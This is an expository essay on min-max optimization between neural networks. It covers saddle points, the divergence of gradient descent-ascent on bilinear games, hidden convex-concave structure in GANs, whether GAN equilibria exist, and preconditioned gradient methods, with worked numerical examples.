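# Hidden convexity and overparameterization in min-max games between neural networks

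## Two networks in one game, and what it means for training to converge

A min-max game between neural networks is a training problem in which two networks share one loss function. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights, and the loss is a single number that depends on both networks. Training changes the first network's weights, θ, to lower the loss, and changes the second network's weights, φ, to raise the same loss:

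min over θ, max over φ, of ℓ(θ, φ)

Each side is usually called a "player", though a player here is only a set of weights and a rule for updating them. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

The familiar example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces. A discriminator takes a picture and returns a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture came from the real data. The loss is the average of log D over real pictures plus the average of log(1 − D) over generated ones. If the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, the discriminator can do no better than return 1/2 for every picture, and the loss is 2 log(1/2), about −1.39. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) notes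 that in practice people often give the generator a different loss, and then the game is no longer zero-sum. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) lists other problems with the same min-max form, including robust reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and safety debates between language models.

When a single network trains, a falling loss shows progress. In a game, one network is trained to lower the loss and the other to raise it, so a flat loss curve may mean either that training has finished or that the two networks' updates are cancelling out. Convergence therefore has to be defined in some other way.

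### What counts as a solution

Write L(x, y) for a loss in which one player picks x to make it small and the other picks y to make it large. A saddle point is a pair (x\*, y\*) with

L(x\*, y) ≤ L(x\*, y\*) ≤ L(x, y\*) for every x and y.

In a two-player zero-sum game, "saddle point" and "Nash equilibrium" both mean a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

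A min-max game need not have a saddle point. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the loss sin(x + y) as an example. The second player can make the sine equal 1 for any x, and the first can make it −1 for any y, so whoever moves last gets their best outcome. No pair (x, y) satisfies the two inequalities, even if each player can make only small changes.

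Convexity rules this out. A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph:

f(tx + (1 − t)x′) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(x′) for every t between 0 and 1.

x² is convex, and so is any linear function. A function is concave if its negative is convex. A loss is convex-concave if it is convex in x for each fixed y and concave in y for each fixed x. The minimax theorem applies when the loss is continuous and convex-concave and each player chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set. It guarantees that a saddle point exists and that the order of play does not matter, meaning that min over x of max over y equals max over y of min over x. This common number is the value of the game. Von Neumann proved the theorem in 1928 for games with a payoff matrix, and later authors extended it.

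Convexity also makes local information enough. If the loss is convex-concave and the players can choose any x and y at all, then every point where both gradients vanish is a saddle point, a fact that Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, take as their starting definition of a solution. (The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss, one per adjustable number.)

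To say how far a pair is from a saddle point, the literature uses the duality gap:

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of L(x, y′) − min over x′ of L(x′, y)

This gap is the total the two players could still gain if each switched to a best response. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) note in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that, for matrix games, the gap is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium. For L = xy with x and y each between −1 and 1, the gap is |x| + |y|.

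Without convexity, finding a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. Many researchers therefore settle for a local Nash equilibrium, a pair that need only satisfy the saddle inequalities against small moves. How much worse a local equilibrium can be than a global one depends on how the weights enter the loss. To explain this, we first need to describe the gradient methods.

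### Gradient steps on xy

Gradient descent-ascent, GDA for short, moves each player a small step η along its own slope, with both players updating at once:

x_new = x − η ∂L/∂x(x, y)
y_new = y + η ∂L/∂y(x, y)

The alternating form, AltGDA, differs in one place. The second player's slope is taken after the first player has moved:

x_new = x − η ∂L/∂x(x, y)
y_new = y + η ∂L/∂y(x_new, y)

According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), practitioners mostly use the alternating form for GANs, although most theory covers the simultaneous form.

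Take L = xy. It is linear in each variable, hence convex-concave, and its only saddle point is (0, 0). GDA gives x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx. Square both, add them, and the cross terms cancel:

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. After 100 steps it is 2.7 times what it was, and after 1,000 about 21,000 times. Each update is at right angles to the line from the origin to the current point, so it moves along the tangent of a circle around the origin and lands outside that circle. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) proves that GDA fails on this game whenever the step sizes are constant, non-negative, or the same for both players, which rules out the usual step-size schedules.

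AltGDA does better, but it does not converge either. Each step leaves x² − ηxy + y² unchanged, so for η = 0.1 the iterates stay on a nearly circular ellipse. From (1, 0), their squared distance from the origin stays between about 0.95 and 1.05, and each lap takes about 63 steps. A convex-concave loss therefore does not guarantee that the last iterate, the pair of values training ends with, reaches the solution.

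Adding x²/2 − y²/2 to the loss keeps the saddle point at (0, 0) but changes the GDA update to x_new = 0.9x − 0.1y and y_new = 0.9y + 0.1x. The squared distance now shrinks by a factor of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 per step, so after 100 steps it is about two billionths of its starting value. The sideways push still contributes the 0.1², but the new terms add an inward pull that outweighs it. AltGDA converges slightly faster on the same game, with an average factor of 0.81. This fits the general result in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024), which proves that alternation is faster on losses of this type.

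The added terms made the loss strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. A function f is strongly convex with modulus μ if f(x) − (μ/2)‖x‖² is still convex, which means f curves upward at least as fast as a parabola of curvature μ. It is strongly concave if −f is strongly convex. Here μ = 1 for both variables. When x and y are unrestricted, the duality gap in this game equals x² + y², so each GDA step cuts the gap by 18%.

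The amount of strong convexity matters too. With μ = 0.01 instead of 1 and the same step size of 0.1, the factor is 0.999² + 0.1², or about 1.008, so GDA still spirals outward. It then converges only with a step size below about 0.02. Adding curvature can also move the solution. The saddle point did not move here because it was already at the origin, but adding the same two terms to the game (x − 1)(y − 1) moves its saddle point from (1, 1) to (1, 0).

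Some methods converge on xy without changing the loss. Shugart and colleagues proved that AltGDA with negative momentum, where each step partly undoes the previous one, converges on every smooth convex-concave loss, as do older methods that take the gradient at a look-ahead point. Averaging the iterates also works if the updates alternate. Gidel and colleagues showed that on xy the average of the AltGDA iterates converges to the origin, while the average of the GDA iterates diverges. But averaging is awkward for neural networks, which is why the last iterate gets so much attention. Averaging two networks' weights does not generally average their outputs, so a guarantee about averaged strategies may not hold for a network with averaged weights.

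### Training moves weights, and the loss sees outputs

The xy example relied on a loss that is convex-concave in the parameters being trained. With neural networks, the loss is almost never convex-concave in the weights. The GAN loss is still convex-concave in the networks' outputs, because it is linear in the probabilities that the generator assigns to pictures and concave in the discriminator's answers D. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) recalls an argument by Ian Goodfellow, who introduced GANs, that standard convex theory would give convergence if training could update those outputs directly. But training updates the weights, and the maps from weights to outputs, F(θ) for the first player and G(φ) for the second, are nonlinear, so the loss can stop being convex-concave when written in terms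 of the weights.

A small example shows how badly this can end. Keep the strongly convex-concave game from above, now written in outputs u and v:

L = uv + u²/2 − v²/2

Its saddle point is (0, 0) and its value is 0. Let the second player control v directly, while the first player controls u only through a single weight θ, with u = 2 + 3θ² − θ³. At θ = 0 the output is u = 2, and any small change to θ raises it, though the first player wants a smaller u. The second player's best reply to u = 2 is v = 2. Neither player gains from a small move, so this pair is a local Nash equilibrium in the weights, and GDA with small enough steps converges to it from any nearby start. The loss there is 4. A weight of about 3.2 would give u = 0 and allow the true solution, but u rises before it falls as θ increases from 0 to that weight. If the 2 in the formula is replaced by a larger number c, the loss at this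 equilibrium becomes c², which can be arbitrarily far from the value of the game.

This can happen with other formulas too. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) proved that one can construct output maps for which GDA ends at such meaningless points from a set of starting weights of positive measure, so a random start has a positive probability of ending at one. Using a different local definition does not obviously help. Jin and colleagues argued that local Nash is the wrong notion for GANs, where one network in effect moves first, and proposed "local minimax" points instead, but the trap above is also a local minimax point.

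The chain rule shows what went wrong at θ = 0. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is the slope of the loss with respect to the output times the slope of the output with respect to the weight. The first factor was 4, a strong push in the right direction, but the second was 0, so their product was 0.

With many weights and many outputs, the second factor becomes a matrix, the Jacobian J. It has one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry is the derivative of that output with respect to that weight. Suppose a network has two weights and two outputs, with

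u₁ = θ₁ + 0.9θ₂
u₂ = 0.9θ₁ + θ₂

so that J has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Raise both weights together and both outputs rise by 1.9 times as much. Raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount, and the outputs move apart, but by only 0.1 times as much. These two factors are the singular values of J, the amounts by which the matrix stretches its most and least responsive directions. The smaller one, σ_min, is 0.1 here. Gradient training feels it twice, since J first translates the wish for a change in outputs into a change in weights and then translates that change back into outputs. An equally strong push therefore moves the two outputs together at a rate of 1.9² = 3.61 and apart at a rate of 0.1² = 0.01, which is 361 times slower. If the 0.9s were 1s, σ_min would be zero, the outputs would always be equal, and no training could separate them. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis read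 σ_min near zero in just this way: some strategies remain unexplored, and training may converge inside a subspace that does not contain the solution.

The obvious way to try to keep σ_min above zero is to add weights. A network with 10 outputs and 1,000 training examples has 10,000 output numbers to fit, so J has 10,000 rows. With fewer than 10,000 weights, there is always some combination of outputs that no small change of weights can move, and σ_min is zero. Overparameterization means having many more weights than output numbers to fit, usually by making the hidden layers wide. This makes it possible for σ_min to be well above zero but does not guarantee it. If two training examples are identical, for instance, their outputs are identical at any width, and two rows of J coincide. J also changes as the weights change, so a network that starts well conditioned can become badly conditioned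 during training. Researchers had already shown that wide networks trained on their own can reach global optima. Flokas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this result might carry over to GANs, whose traps they attributed in large part to bad local optima of the individual networks.

GDA reaches the solution under strong convexity when it updates the outputs directly, but a Jacobian with a zero singular value can stop it far from the solution. The open questions are whether convexity in the outputs can still make GDA converge when it updates the weights, and how wide the two networks must be to keep σ_min above zero all the way to the solution.

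## Where the convexity is: losses seen as functions of outputs and distributions

In terms of the two networks' outputs, F(θ) and G(φ), the training problem is

min over θ, max over φ, of L(F(θ), G(φ))

and Flokas and colleagues call it a hidden convex-concave game if L is convex in the first output and concave in the second. The definition puts no condition on the loss as a function of θ and φ.

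A von Neumann solution of such a game is a pair of weights whose outputs form a saddle point of L when the players choose outputs directly. This condition is much stronger than being a local Nash equilibrium in the weights. In the earlier example, the trap at θ = 0 is a local Nash equilibrium but not a von Neumann solution. The weight near 3.2, paired with v = 0, is a von Neumann solution.

Many different weights can produce the same saddle point, since renumbering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its output. It may also be that no weights produce it. L may not even have a saddle point. For example, if L(u, v) = u + v and both outputs can be any real number, each player can always do better. Flokas and colleagues assume that L has at least one saddle point.

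Whoever analyses the game chooses what counts as an "output", and a loss may be convex in the outputs under one choice but not under another.

### The GAN loss as a function of distributions

A generator produces pictures, so the obvious choice is to treat the pictures as its output. The GAN loss is not convex in them. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, use the distribution of the pictures instead. If there are finitely many possible pictures x, and the generator produces x with probability p_G(x), the original GAN loss is

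V = Σ p_data(x) log D(x) + Σ p_G(x) log(1 − D(x))

V is linear in p_G, and therefore convex, because each p_G(x) appears once, multiplied by a number that does not depend on the generator. V is also concave in D, because each D(x) appears in the form a log D(x) + b log(1 − D(x)), where a and b are never negative.

The smallest case has two possible "pictures", heads and tails. Let the data be flips of a fair coin. The generator has one weight and produces heads with probability q = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The discriminator answers D_H for heads and D_T for tails. Then

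V = ½ log D_H + ½ log D_T + q log(1 − D_H) + (1 − q) log(1 − D_T)

When the discriminator is fixed at D_H = 0.8 and D_T = 0.2, the loss is −1.14 − 1.39q, which is a straight line in q. As a function of θ, the loss is an S-shaped curve that is neither convex nor concave. At θ = −4, −2 and 0 it is −1.16, −1.30 and −1.83. The middle value lies above the average of the other two, which rules out convexity. At θ = 0, 2 and 4 it is −1.83, −2.36 and −2.50. The middle value lies below the average of the other two, which rules out concavity.

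When q = ½, the generator matches the data, so the discriminator's best response, as in any GAN, is to output ½ on every input. With this discriminator, the loss is −2 log 2 (about −1.39) for every q, so the generator cannot gain by changing q, and the pair is the saddle point. Only θ = 0 gives q = ½, so the von Neumann solution is θ = 0 together with this discriminator.

For any generator, the discriminator's best reply is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)). Substituting this into V gives −2 log 2 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_G, which measures how far apart they are and is zero only when they are equal. For example, if q = 0.9, the best reply is 0.36 for heads and 0.83 for tails, and the loss is −1.18, about 0.20 above the value of the game.

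The discriminator's half of the solution also has a simple explanation, given by Flokas and colleagues. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its probability on the pictures with the highest D. If D_H = 0.8 and D_T = 0.2, it produces heads every time. The generator can therefore exploit any discriminator that rates some pictures above others, so the best discriminator to commit to in advance gives every picture the same rating.

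"Linear in p_G" refers to averaging generators by mixing their distributions. The average of generators A and B draws each picture from A or B with equal probability. Averaging their pictures would instead blur two faces together, and averaging their weights could have unpredictable results. The loss is convex in the density of the samples but not in their positions, which matters for the proofs about wide GANs discussed later.

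### Other losses with the same structure

The f-GAN family replaces the logarithms with a convex function f for which f(1) = 0. Its loss is

average of D(x) over real pictures − average of f\*(D(x)) over generated ones

where f\*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over all t. The loss is again linear in p_G. Since f\* is a maximum of straight lines, it is convex, so −f\* is concave and so is the loss in D. If the generator can produce any distribution, the solution is p_G = p_data with D equal to the constant f′(1), and the loss there is 0.

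The Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, uses the average of D over real pictures minus the average of D over generated ones. D can be any real number, but it must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that D(x) and D(x′) may differ by no more than the distance between x and x′. The average of two such functions is also 1-Lipschitz, so the constraint keeps the discriminator's set convex. The loss is linear in p_G and linear in D. In the coin example, with heads and tails at distance 1, it is

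V = (½ − q)(D_H − D_T)

This is the xy game again, with x = ½ − q and y = D_H − D_T. The WGAN loss therefore has no curvature in either output, whereas the original GAN loss is strongly concave in D. GDA spirals outward on xy even when it updates x and y directly, so WGAN training can be unstable even without any difficulty from the map from weights to outputs.

In adversarial training, an attacker perturbs a classifier's input to make its loss large. This game has the same structure if the attacker chooses a probability distribution over perturbations rather than a single perturbation. The loss can have any shape as a function of the perturbation, but the expected loss is linear in the distribution. The expected loss is also convex in the classifier's scores on the perturbed inputs if the classifier uses a convex loss such as cross-entropy.

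Suppose a linear classifier gives the score wδ to an input that the attacker can move to δ = 1 or δ = −1, and the correct label is positive. If the attacker picks δ = 1 with probability π, the cross-entropy loss is

π log(1 + e^(−w)) + (1 − π) log(1 + e^w)

The saddle point is w = 0 and π = ½, with a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the attacker must pick a single δ, there is no saddle point, because against δ = 1 the classifier always does better with a larger w, and against a positive w the attacker does better with δ = −1. Gidel and colleagues point out that in practice an attacker picks the attack after seeing the classifier. The relevant solution is then a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other replies. Such an equilibrium does not require a saddle point.

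Games between policies also fit this pattern, because a policy is a distribution over actions, though games with many steps add complications.

### Which outputs the networks can reach

The minimax theorem also requires each player to choose from a convex set, which is a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its points. A network's outputs are limited to its reachable set, the values that F(θ) takes as θ varies. In the coin example, the reachable set is every q strictly between 0 and 1, which is convex. For most networks, the reachable set is not guaranteed to be convex.

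Matching pennies shows what can go wrong. Each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, the second player wins 1 from the first, and if they differ, the first wins 1 from the second. If the players show heads with probabilities a and b, the first player's expected loss is

L = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

This loss is linear in a and in b, and the saddle point is a = b = ½, with value 0. Suppose each player is a network with no random input that always shows the side with the higher score, so a and b can each be only 0 or 1. In each of the four possible pairs, one player would gain by switching, and the duality gap is 2. There is therefore no equilibrium, even though the loss is still convex-concave in the outputs.

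Making the maps smooth does not fix this. The earlier example sin(x + y), which has no saddle point, is itself a hidden convex-concave game. By the addition formula,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

so if the first player's output is the pair (sin x, cos x) and the second's is (cos y, sin y), the loss is the dot product of the two outputs and is linear in each. If the players could choose any point in the unit disc, both would choose the centre and the loss would be 0. But as x varies, (sin x, cos x) only goes around the edge of the disc and never reaches the centre.

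The standard way to restore convexity is to let each player randomize over whole networks, so that a strategy is a probability distribution over weights. These distributions form a convex set, and the expected loss is linear in each player's distribution. Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2019), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that essentially all existing GAN losses can be relaxed in this way. Gidel and colleagues object that working with distributions over weights is impractical and solves a different problem from the one people train on. This approach also doesn't explain why GANs work with one generator and one discriminator.

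### One large network in place of a mixture

Gidel and colleagues argue that a large network can imitate a mixture of small ones. They assume that the loss is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's output, that it changes at a bounded rate, and that no weight exceeds some bound R in size. They start with small networks, then allow pointwise averages of discriminators and mixtures of the generators' distributions. These averages and mixtures form convex sets, so an equilibrium exists among them, though it may need infinitely many networks.

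They then draw a finite number K of networks at random from each player's mixture at that equilibrium. By a concentration inequality, a large enough sample performs almost as well as the full mixture against every opponent at once. The K they need grows with the number of weights in the opposing network and with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error.

The last step combines the K networks into one. Discriminators are easy to combine by placing their hidden layers side by side and dividing the final weights by K. A combined generator uses the random input to choose which of the original generators to run. Suppose the input z is uniform between 0 and 1 and there are two generators. If z is below ½, the first generator receives 2z, and otherwise the second receives 2z − 1. A network with ReLU units, which output max(0, input), can do this except on a narrow range of z where it switches between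 the two. In matching pennies, a network that shows heads when z is below ½ and tails otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy that the network without a random input could not reach.

The theorem that results is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium. It guarantees a pair of large networks such that

(the most that any small maximizer gets against the large minimizer) − (the least that any small minimizer can hold the large maximizer to) ≤ ε + an error that shrinks as R grows

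This is the duality gap with the best responses limited to small networks. If the large networks have p weights each, the small ones have about ε√p, up to a logarithm and a constant that depends on the game. With ε = 0.1, a network of a million weights therefore has a guarantee against opponents with on the order of 100 weights. Doubling the opponents' size takes about four times as many weights in the large network.

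The result also requires a bilinear loss, which covers the WGAN and matrix games but not the original GAN, whose loss contains logarithms. Generators must use ReLU units and take a single random number as input, while practical generators take many. Gidel and colleagues think the ReLU condition is an artefact of the proof, but they call the extension to more random inputs "very challenging". The proof gives no training procedure, because it starts by sampling from an equilibrium that the minimax theorem shows to exist.

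To test whether gradient training could work outside the theorem's conditions, they tried Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their troops among battlefields and the one with more troops on a field wins it. They used a smoothed version with three fields and small ReLU networks with 16 random inputs. Across 40 runs of gradient descent-ascent, the amount that a best-responding opponent could win fell during training. The networks learned to avoid splitting the troops evenly or putting them all on one field, both of which are easy to exploit. This is encouraging, but the game is tiny, and they estimated the best response from 5,000 sampled strategies.

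### GANs with no Nash equilibrium

A GAN has an equilibrium whenever its generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, even if the set of distributions the generator can produce is not convex. When that generator is paired with a constant discriminator, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) notes that most studies of GAN equilibria assume this case. But Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, argue that the assumption doesn't fit practice, because the usual ways of regularizing a generator stop it from matching the training data exactly.

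An equilibrium can exist even if the generator cannot match the data distribution. Suppose the generator in the coin example cannot produce heads with probability below 0.6. The game still has an equilibrium at q = 0.6, where the discriminator's best reply is 0.45 for heads and 0.56 for tails. The generator would gain by lowering q, but it cannot. Flokas and colleagues prove more generally that, with finitely many possible pictures, an equilibrium exists whenever the generator's reachable set is convex, closed and bounded, whether or not it contains the data distribution.

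In Farnia and Ozdaglar's counterexamples, the generator cannot produce the data distribution, and the set of distributions it can produce is not convex. In a one-dimensional case, the data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal noise and w must lie between −1 and 1, so it can produce only normal distributions with a standard deviation of at most 1.

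When the generator has w = 1 and u = 0, the discriminator's best response D is 0.33 at x = 0, 0.69 at x = ±2 and 0.94 at x = ±3, because the data reach far out and the generator's samples rarely do. The generator's part of the loss, the average of log(1 − D), is −0.58. If D stays fixed, shifting u to 1 or −1 lowers this to about −0.81, since more samples then land where D is high. So this pair is not an equilibrium. After the generator moves, the discriminator's best response changes, and the generator gains by moving again.

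The same thing happens at every other setting of w and u. In the preprint *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020), Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that when the discriminator is at its best reply, the generator's loss is strictly concave in u, so it has no minimum. The theorem still holds in the published version, which also limits the size of u, so unlimited shifts are not the cause. The result covers the original GAN, f-GANs that satisfy a mild condition, a variant of the WGAN with squared distances, and the ordinary WGAN in one dimension.

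The cause in this example is the shape of the reachable set, which does not include all mixtures of the distributions the generator can produce. Allowing mixtures is enough to restore the equilibrium. If u can be any number, the generator can keep w = 1 and draw u from a normal distribution with variance 3. The variances add up to 4, so the samples have the data distribution, and the equilibrium with D = ½ everywhere exists again.

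A convex reachable set is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, the two Wasserstein versions have an equilibrium, even though the reachable set contains only single normal distributions and so is not convex.

They also trained three standard types of GAN on real images, each type separately on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps. Then they froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for up to 10,000 more steps. If the trained pairs had been at a Nash equilibrium, the loss could not have fallen. In all six cases it fell quickly from the start, and the generated images got much worse. The pairs were therefore not at an equilibrium, but the test doesn't show whether no equilibrium existed or training had failed to find one.

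Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker kind of solution, the proximal equilibrium. When the generator changes, the discriminator may readjust, but with a penalty, scaled by a constant λ, for moving away from where it was. A very large λ gives the Nash equilibrium, and λ = 0 gives the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the generator moves first. They prove that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN is a proximal equilibrium for a suitable λ, but the proof again assumes convexity, this time of a set built from the discriminator's best replies. When they repeated the freezing test with λ = 0.1, the loss and the pictures changed little in five of the six cases. The proximal equilibrium describes trained GANs better than the Nash equilibrium does, but its guarantee is weaker, since it rules out a gain for the generator only when the discriminator can readjust.

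### An equilibrium that training does not find

The theorem of Gidel and colleagues explains only part of why people have succeeded in training single pairs of networks, though they present it as an explanation. Convexity in the outputs does not guarantee that the networks can reach an equilibrium, as sin(x + y) shows. The theorem provides part of that guarantee for bilinear games. But even if an equilibrium is reachable, gradient training may not find it, and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list this as a separate problem from whether an equilibrium exists.

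A small WGAN from Flokas and colleagues' paper makes the difference visible. The data are squares of normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance α\*². The generator multiplies standard normal noise by a weight α and squares the result, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a weight v. The loss works out to

V = (α\*² − α²)v

For positive v, the loss v(α\*² − α²) is concave in α, not convex as it should be for the minimizing player. If we treat u = α\*² − α² as the generator's output, the loss becomes uv, which is linear in each output. The generator can reach every u up to α\*², a convex set that includes the solution u = 0, which the weights α\* and −α\* both produce. Gradient descent-ascent still cycles around the solution, both in the continuous-time analysis and in simulations with small steps and large samples.

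Subtracting v²/2 from the loss makes it strongly concave in v and does not move the solution, since v is 0 there. With only this change, the same simulations converge.

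## Algorithms that steer in output space

Because training moves weights rather than outputs, the map between them distorts every gradient step. Several algorithms compute this distortion and undo it.

### Undoing the Jacobian

Suppose the first player's outputs are u = F(θ), and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to u. In output space, the player would move u along −g. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀg. When the steps are very small, gradient training moves the weights with velocity −Jᵀg, and J turns this into an output velocity of

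u̇ = −JJᵀg

where the dot means rate of change. The distortion comes from the matrix K = JJᵀ, the tangent kernel. This matrix is why the outputs in the earlier two-weight example move together 361 times faster than apart.

A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the weight gradient before each update. It changes the output velocity to −JPJᵀg, so the ideal P would make JPJᵀ the identity matrix. *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) uses P = (JᵀJ)⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix except along the directions it maps to zero, where the pseudo-inverse is also zero.

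To see why this works, follow the part of g that lies along one singular direction of J, with singular value σ. Jᵀ multiplies it by σ, P divides it by σ², and J multiplies it by σ again:

σ × (1/σ²) × σ = 1

If σ is zero, JPJᵀ removes this part of g. JPJᵀ is therefore the orthogonal projection onto the output directions that a small change of weights can produce. If J has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, JPJᵀ removes nothing and u̇ = −g.

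In the two-weight example, the preconditioned outputs move in the same direction as fast as they move in opposite directions. If the 0.9s in that example were 1s, a push of −1 on the first output alone would move both outputs by −½, which is the closest the weights can come to moving only the first output by −1.

### A distance that can only shrink

Put both players' outputs into one vector z = (u, v), and let g(z) = (∂L/∂u, −∂L/∂v) hold both players' gradients. The minus sign is there because the second player raises L. The game is monotone if

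(g(z′) − g(z)) · (z′ − z) ≥ 0 for all z and z′.

It is strictly monotone if the left side is positive whenever z and z′ differ, and strongly monotone with modulus μ if the left side is at least μ‖z′ − z‖². If a single player minimizes a smooth loss, the game is monotone exactly when the loss is convex. Every smooth convex-concave game is monotone, and the definition also covers games that have many players or are not zero-sum.

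If L = uv, then g(z) = (v, −u) and the left side is always zero, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. If L = uv + u²/2 − v²/2, the cross terms cancel and the left side is ‖z′ − z‖², so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 1.

Now let z\* be a saddle point at which g is zero. If both Jacobians have full row rank, the preconditioner gives ż = −g(z), and the squared distance to z\* changes at the rate

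d/dt ½‖z − z\*‖² = −g(z) · (z − z\*)

In a monotone game, the distance from the outputs z to the solution z\* never increases. When the payoff is uv, the distance stays constant and the outputs circle the solution forever. In a strictly monotone game, the distance keeps falling until z reaches z\*. If a Jacobian lacks full row rank, the projection enters the expression for the distance's rate of change, which can then become positive, and the argument fails.

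Mladenovic, Sakos and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Natural Gradient Flows in Hidden Convex-Concave Games and GANs*, built the first method of this kind. It adapts the natural gradient, an older idea that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the outputs rather than the weights. The weights follow

θ̇ = −A⁻¹∇_θℓ and φ̇ = B⁻¹∇_φℓ

where A is the average of ∇F(x)∇F(x)ᵀ over the data points x, and B is the same for G. Apart from a constant factor, A is JᵀJ. For a player with one output, A⁻¹ just divides the weight gradient by the squared length of the output's gradient.

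Gidel (2022) states the theorem in *Can we optimize and learn in nonconvex-nonconcave game?*, a talk about this work. The loss must be an average over pairs of data points, and each term may depend on only one number from each network. The GAN loss has this form if the generator's number is the density it assigns to an image, divided by the data density. The outputs converge to the solution if the terms are strictly convex-concave and the gradients ∇F(x) at the different data points stay linearly independent throughout training, as do those of G.

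Linear independence means that J keeps full row rank. Gidel reported that large enough networks satisfied this condition in practice, and compared it to the assumption that ordinary training never passes exactly through a saddle point. Determining how much width guarantees the condition is a separate problem. The theorem also describes a continuous flow, while a computer must take finite steps.

### One finite step

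Let the first player's output be q = sigmoid(θ), let the second player control v directly, and let

L = (q − ½)v + ½(q − ½)² − ½v²

The saddle point is q = ½ and v = 0. At the starting point θ = 4 and v = 0, q = 0.982, the slope of the sigmoid is J = q(1 − q) = 0.0177, and g = v + q − ½ = 0.482. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent-ascent on the outputs would lower q by 0.0482, to 0.934.

Plain GDA on the weights changes θ by −0.1 × 0.0177 × 0.482 = −0.00085. This lowers q by 0.000015, about 3,200 times less than the intended 0.0482. The preconditioner divides the weight gradient by J², so θ changes by −0.0482/0.0177 = −2.73, to 1.27. This lowers q to 0.781, a fall about four times as large as intended. The step overshoots because it uses the sigmoid's slope at θ = 4, and the sigmoid gets steeper as θ falls from there to 1.27. With a step size of 0.01, the match is better: q falls by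 0.0055, compared with the intended 0.0048.

Sakos and colleagues turned this step into an algorithm for any number of players, preconditioned hidden gradient descent, or PHGD. At step t, each player updates its weights by

θ_new = θ − γ_t (JᵀJ)⁺V

where γ_t is the step size and V is an estimate of the gradient of the player's own loss, usually from a random sample of data. Each player needs only its own Jacobian. The analysis rests on two assumptions:

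1. The estimates V are correct on average, their mean square is bounded, and for each random sample the gradient changes smoothly with the weights.
2. At every possible setting of the weights, all singular values of J lie between two positive constants, σ_min and σ_max.

Theorem 1 of Sakos and colleagues covers all hidden monotone games. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the average of the outputs approaches equilibrium, and its error, by a measure similar to the duality gap, shrinks like log t/√t. To use this result, a player needs weights that produce the average output, but they concede that such weights "cannot be efficiently computed" in general.

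Theorem 2 avoids averaging but requires hidden strong monotonicity. With step sizes γ/t, the expected squared distance between the current outputs and the solution shrinks like 1/t. The theorem states the condition γ > μ, but its proof uses γ > 1/(2μ). For μ = 0.1, the proof requires γ > 5 rather than γ > 0.1.

Theorem 3 assumes exact gradients instead of random estimates. With a small constant step size, the squared distance then falls at least as fast as ρᵗ for some ρ below 1, the same kind of geometric rate that gradient descent-ascent has when it updates the outputs directly. The conditioning of J still matters because, although the preconditioner removes σ_min from the output velocity, the largest step size that the proof allows shrinks at least as fast as σ_min². Steps must be small because, as in the sigmoid example, a modest change in output needs a large change in weight where the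 slope is small, and the straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate.

*Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* (D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues, 2024) proves that two of the assumptions conflict. The proofs also use a bounded set of outputs, but no smooth map can have both bounded outputs and singular values that satisfy Assumption 2. With one weight and one output, if the slope never drops below σ_min, the output keeps growing as the weight grows, so it cannot stay bounded. Probabilities are bounded, so a sigmoid output breaks Assumption 2. The sigmoid's slope falls from 0.018 at θ = 4 to 0.00005 at θ = 10.

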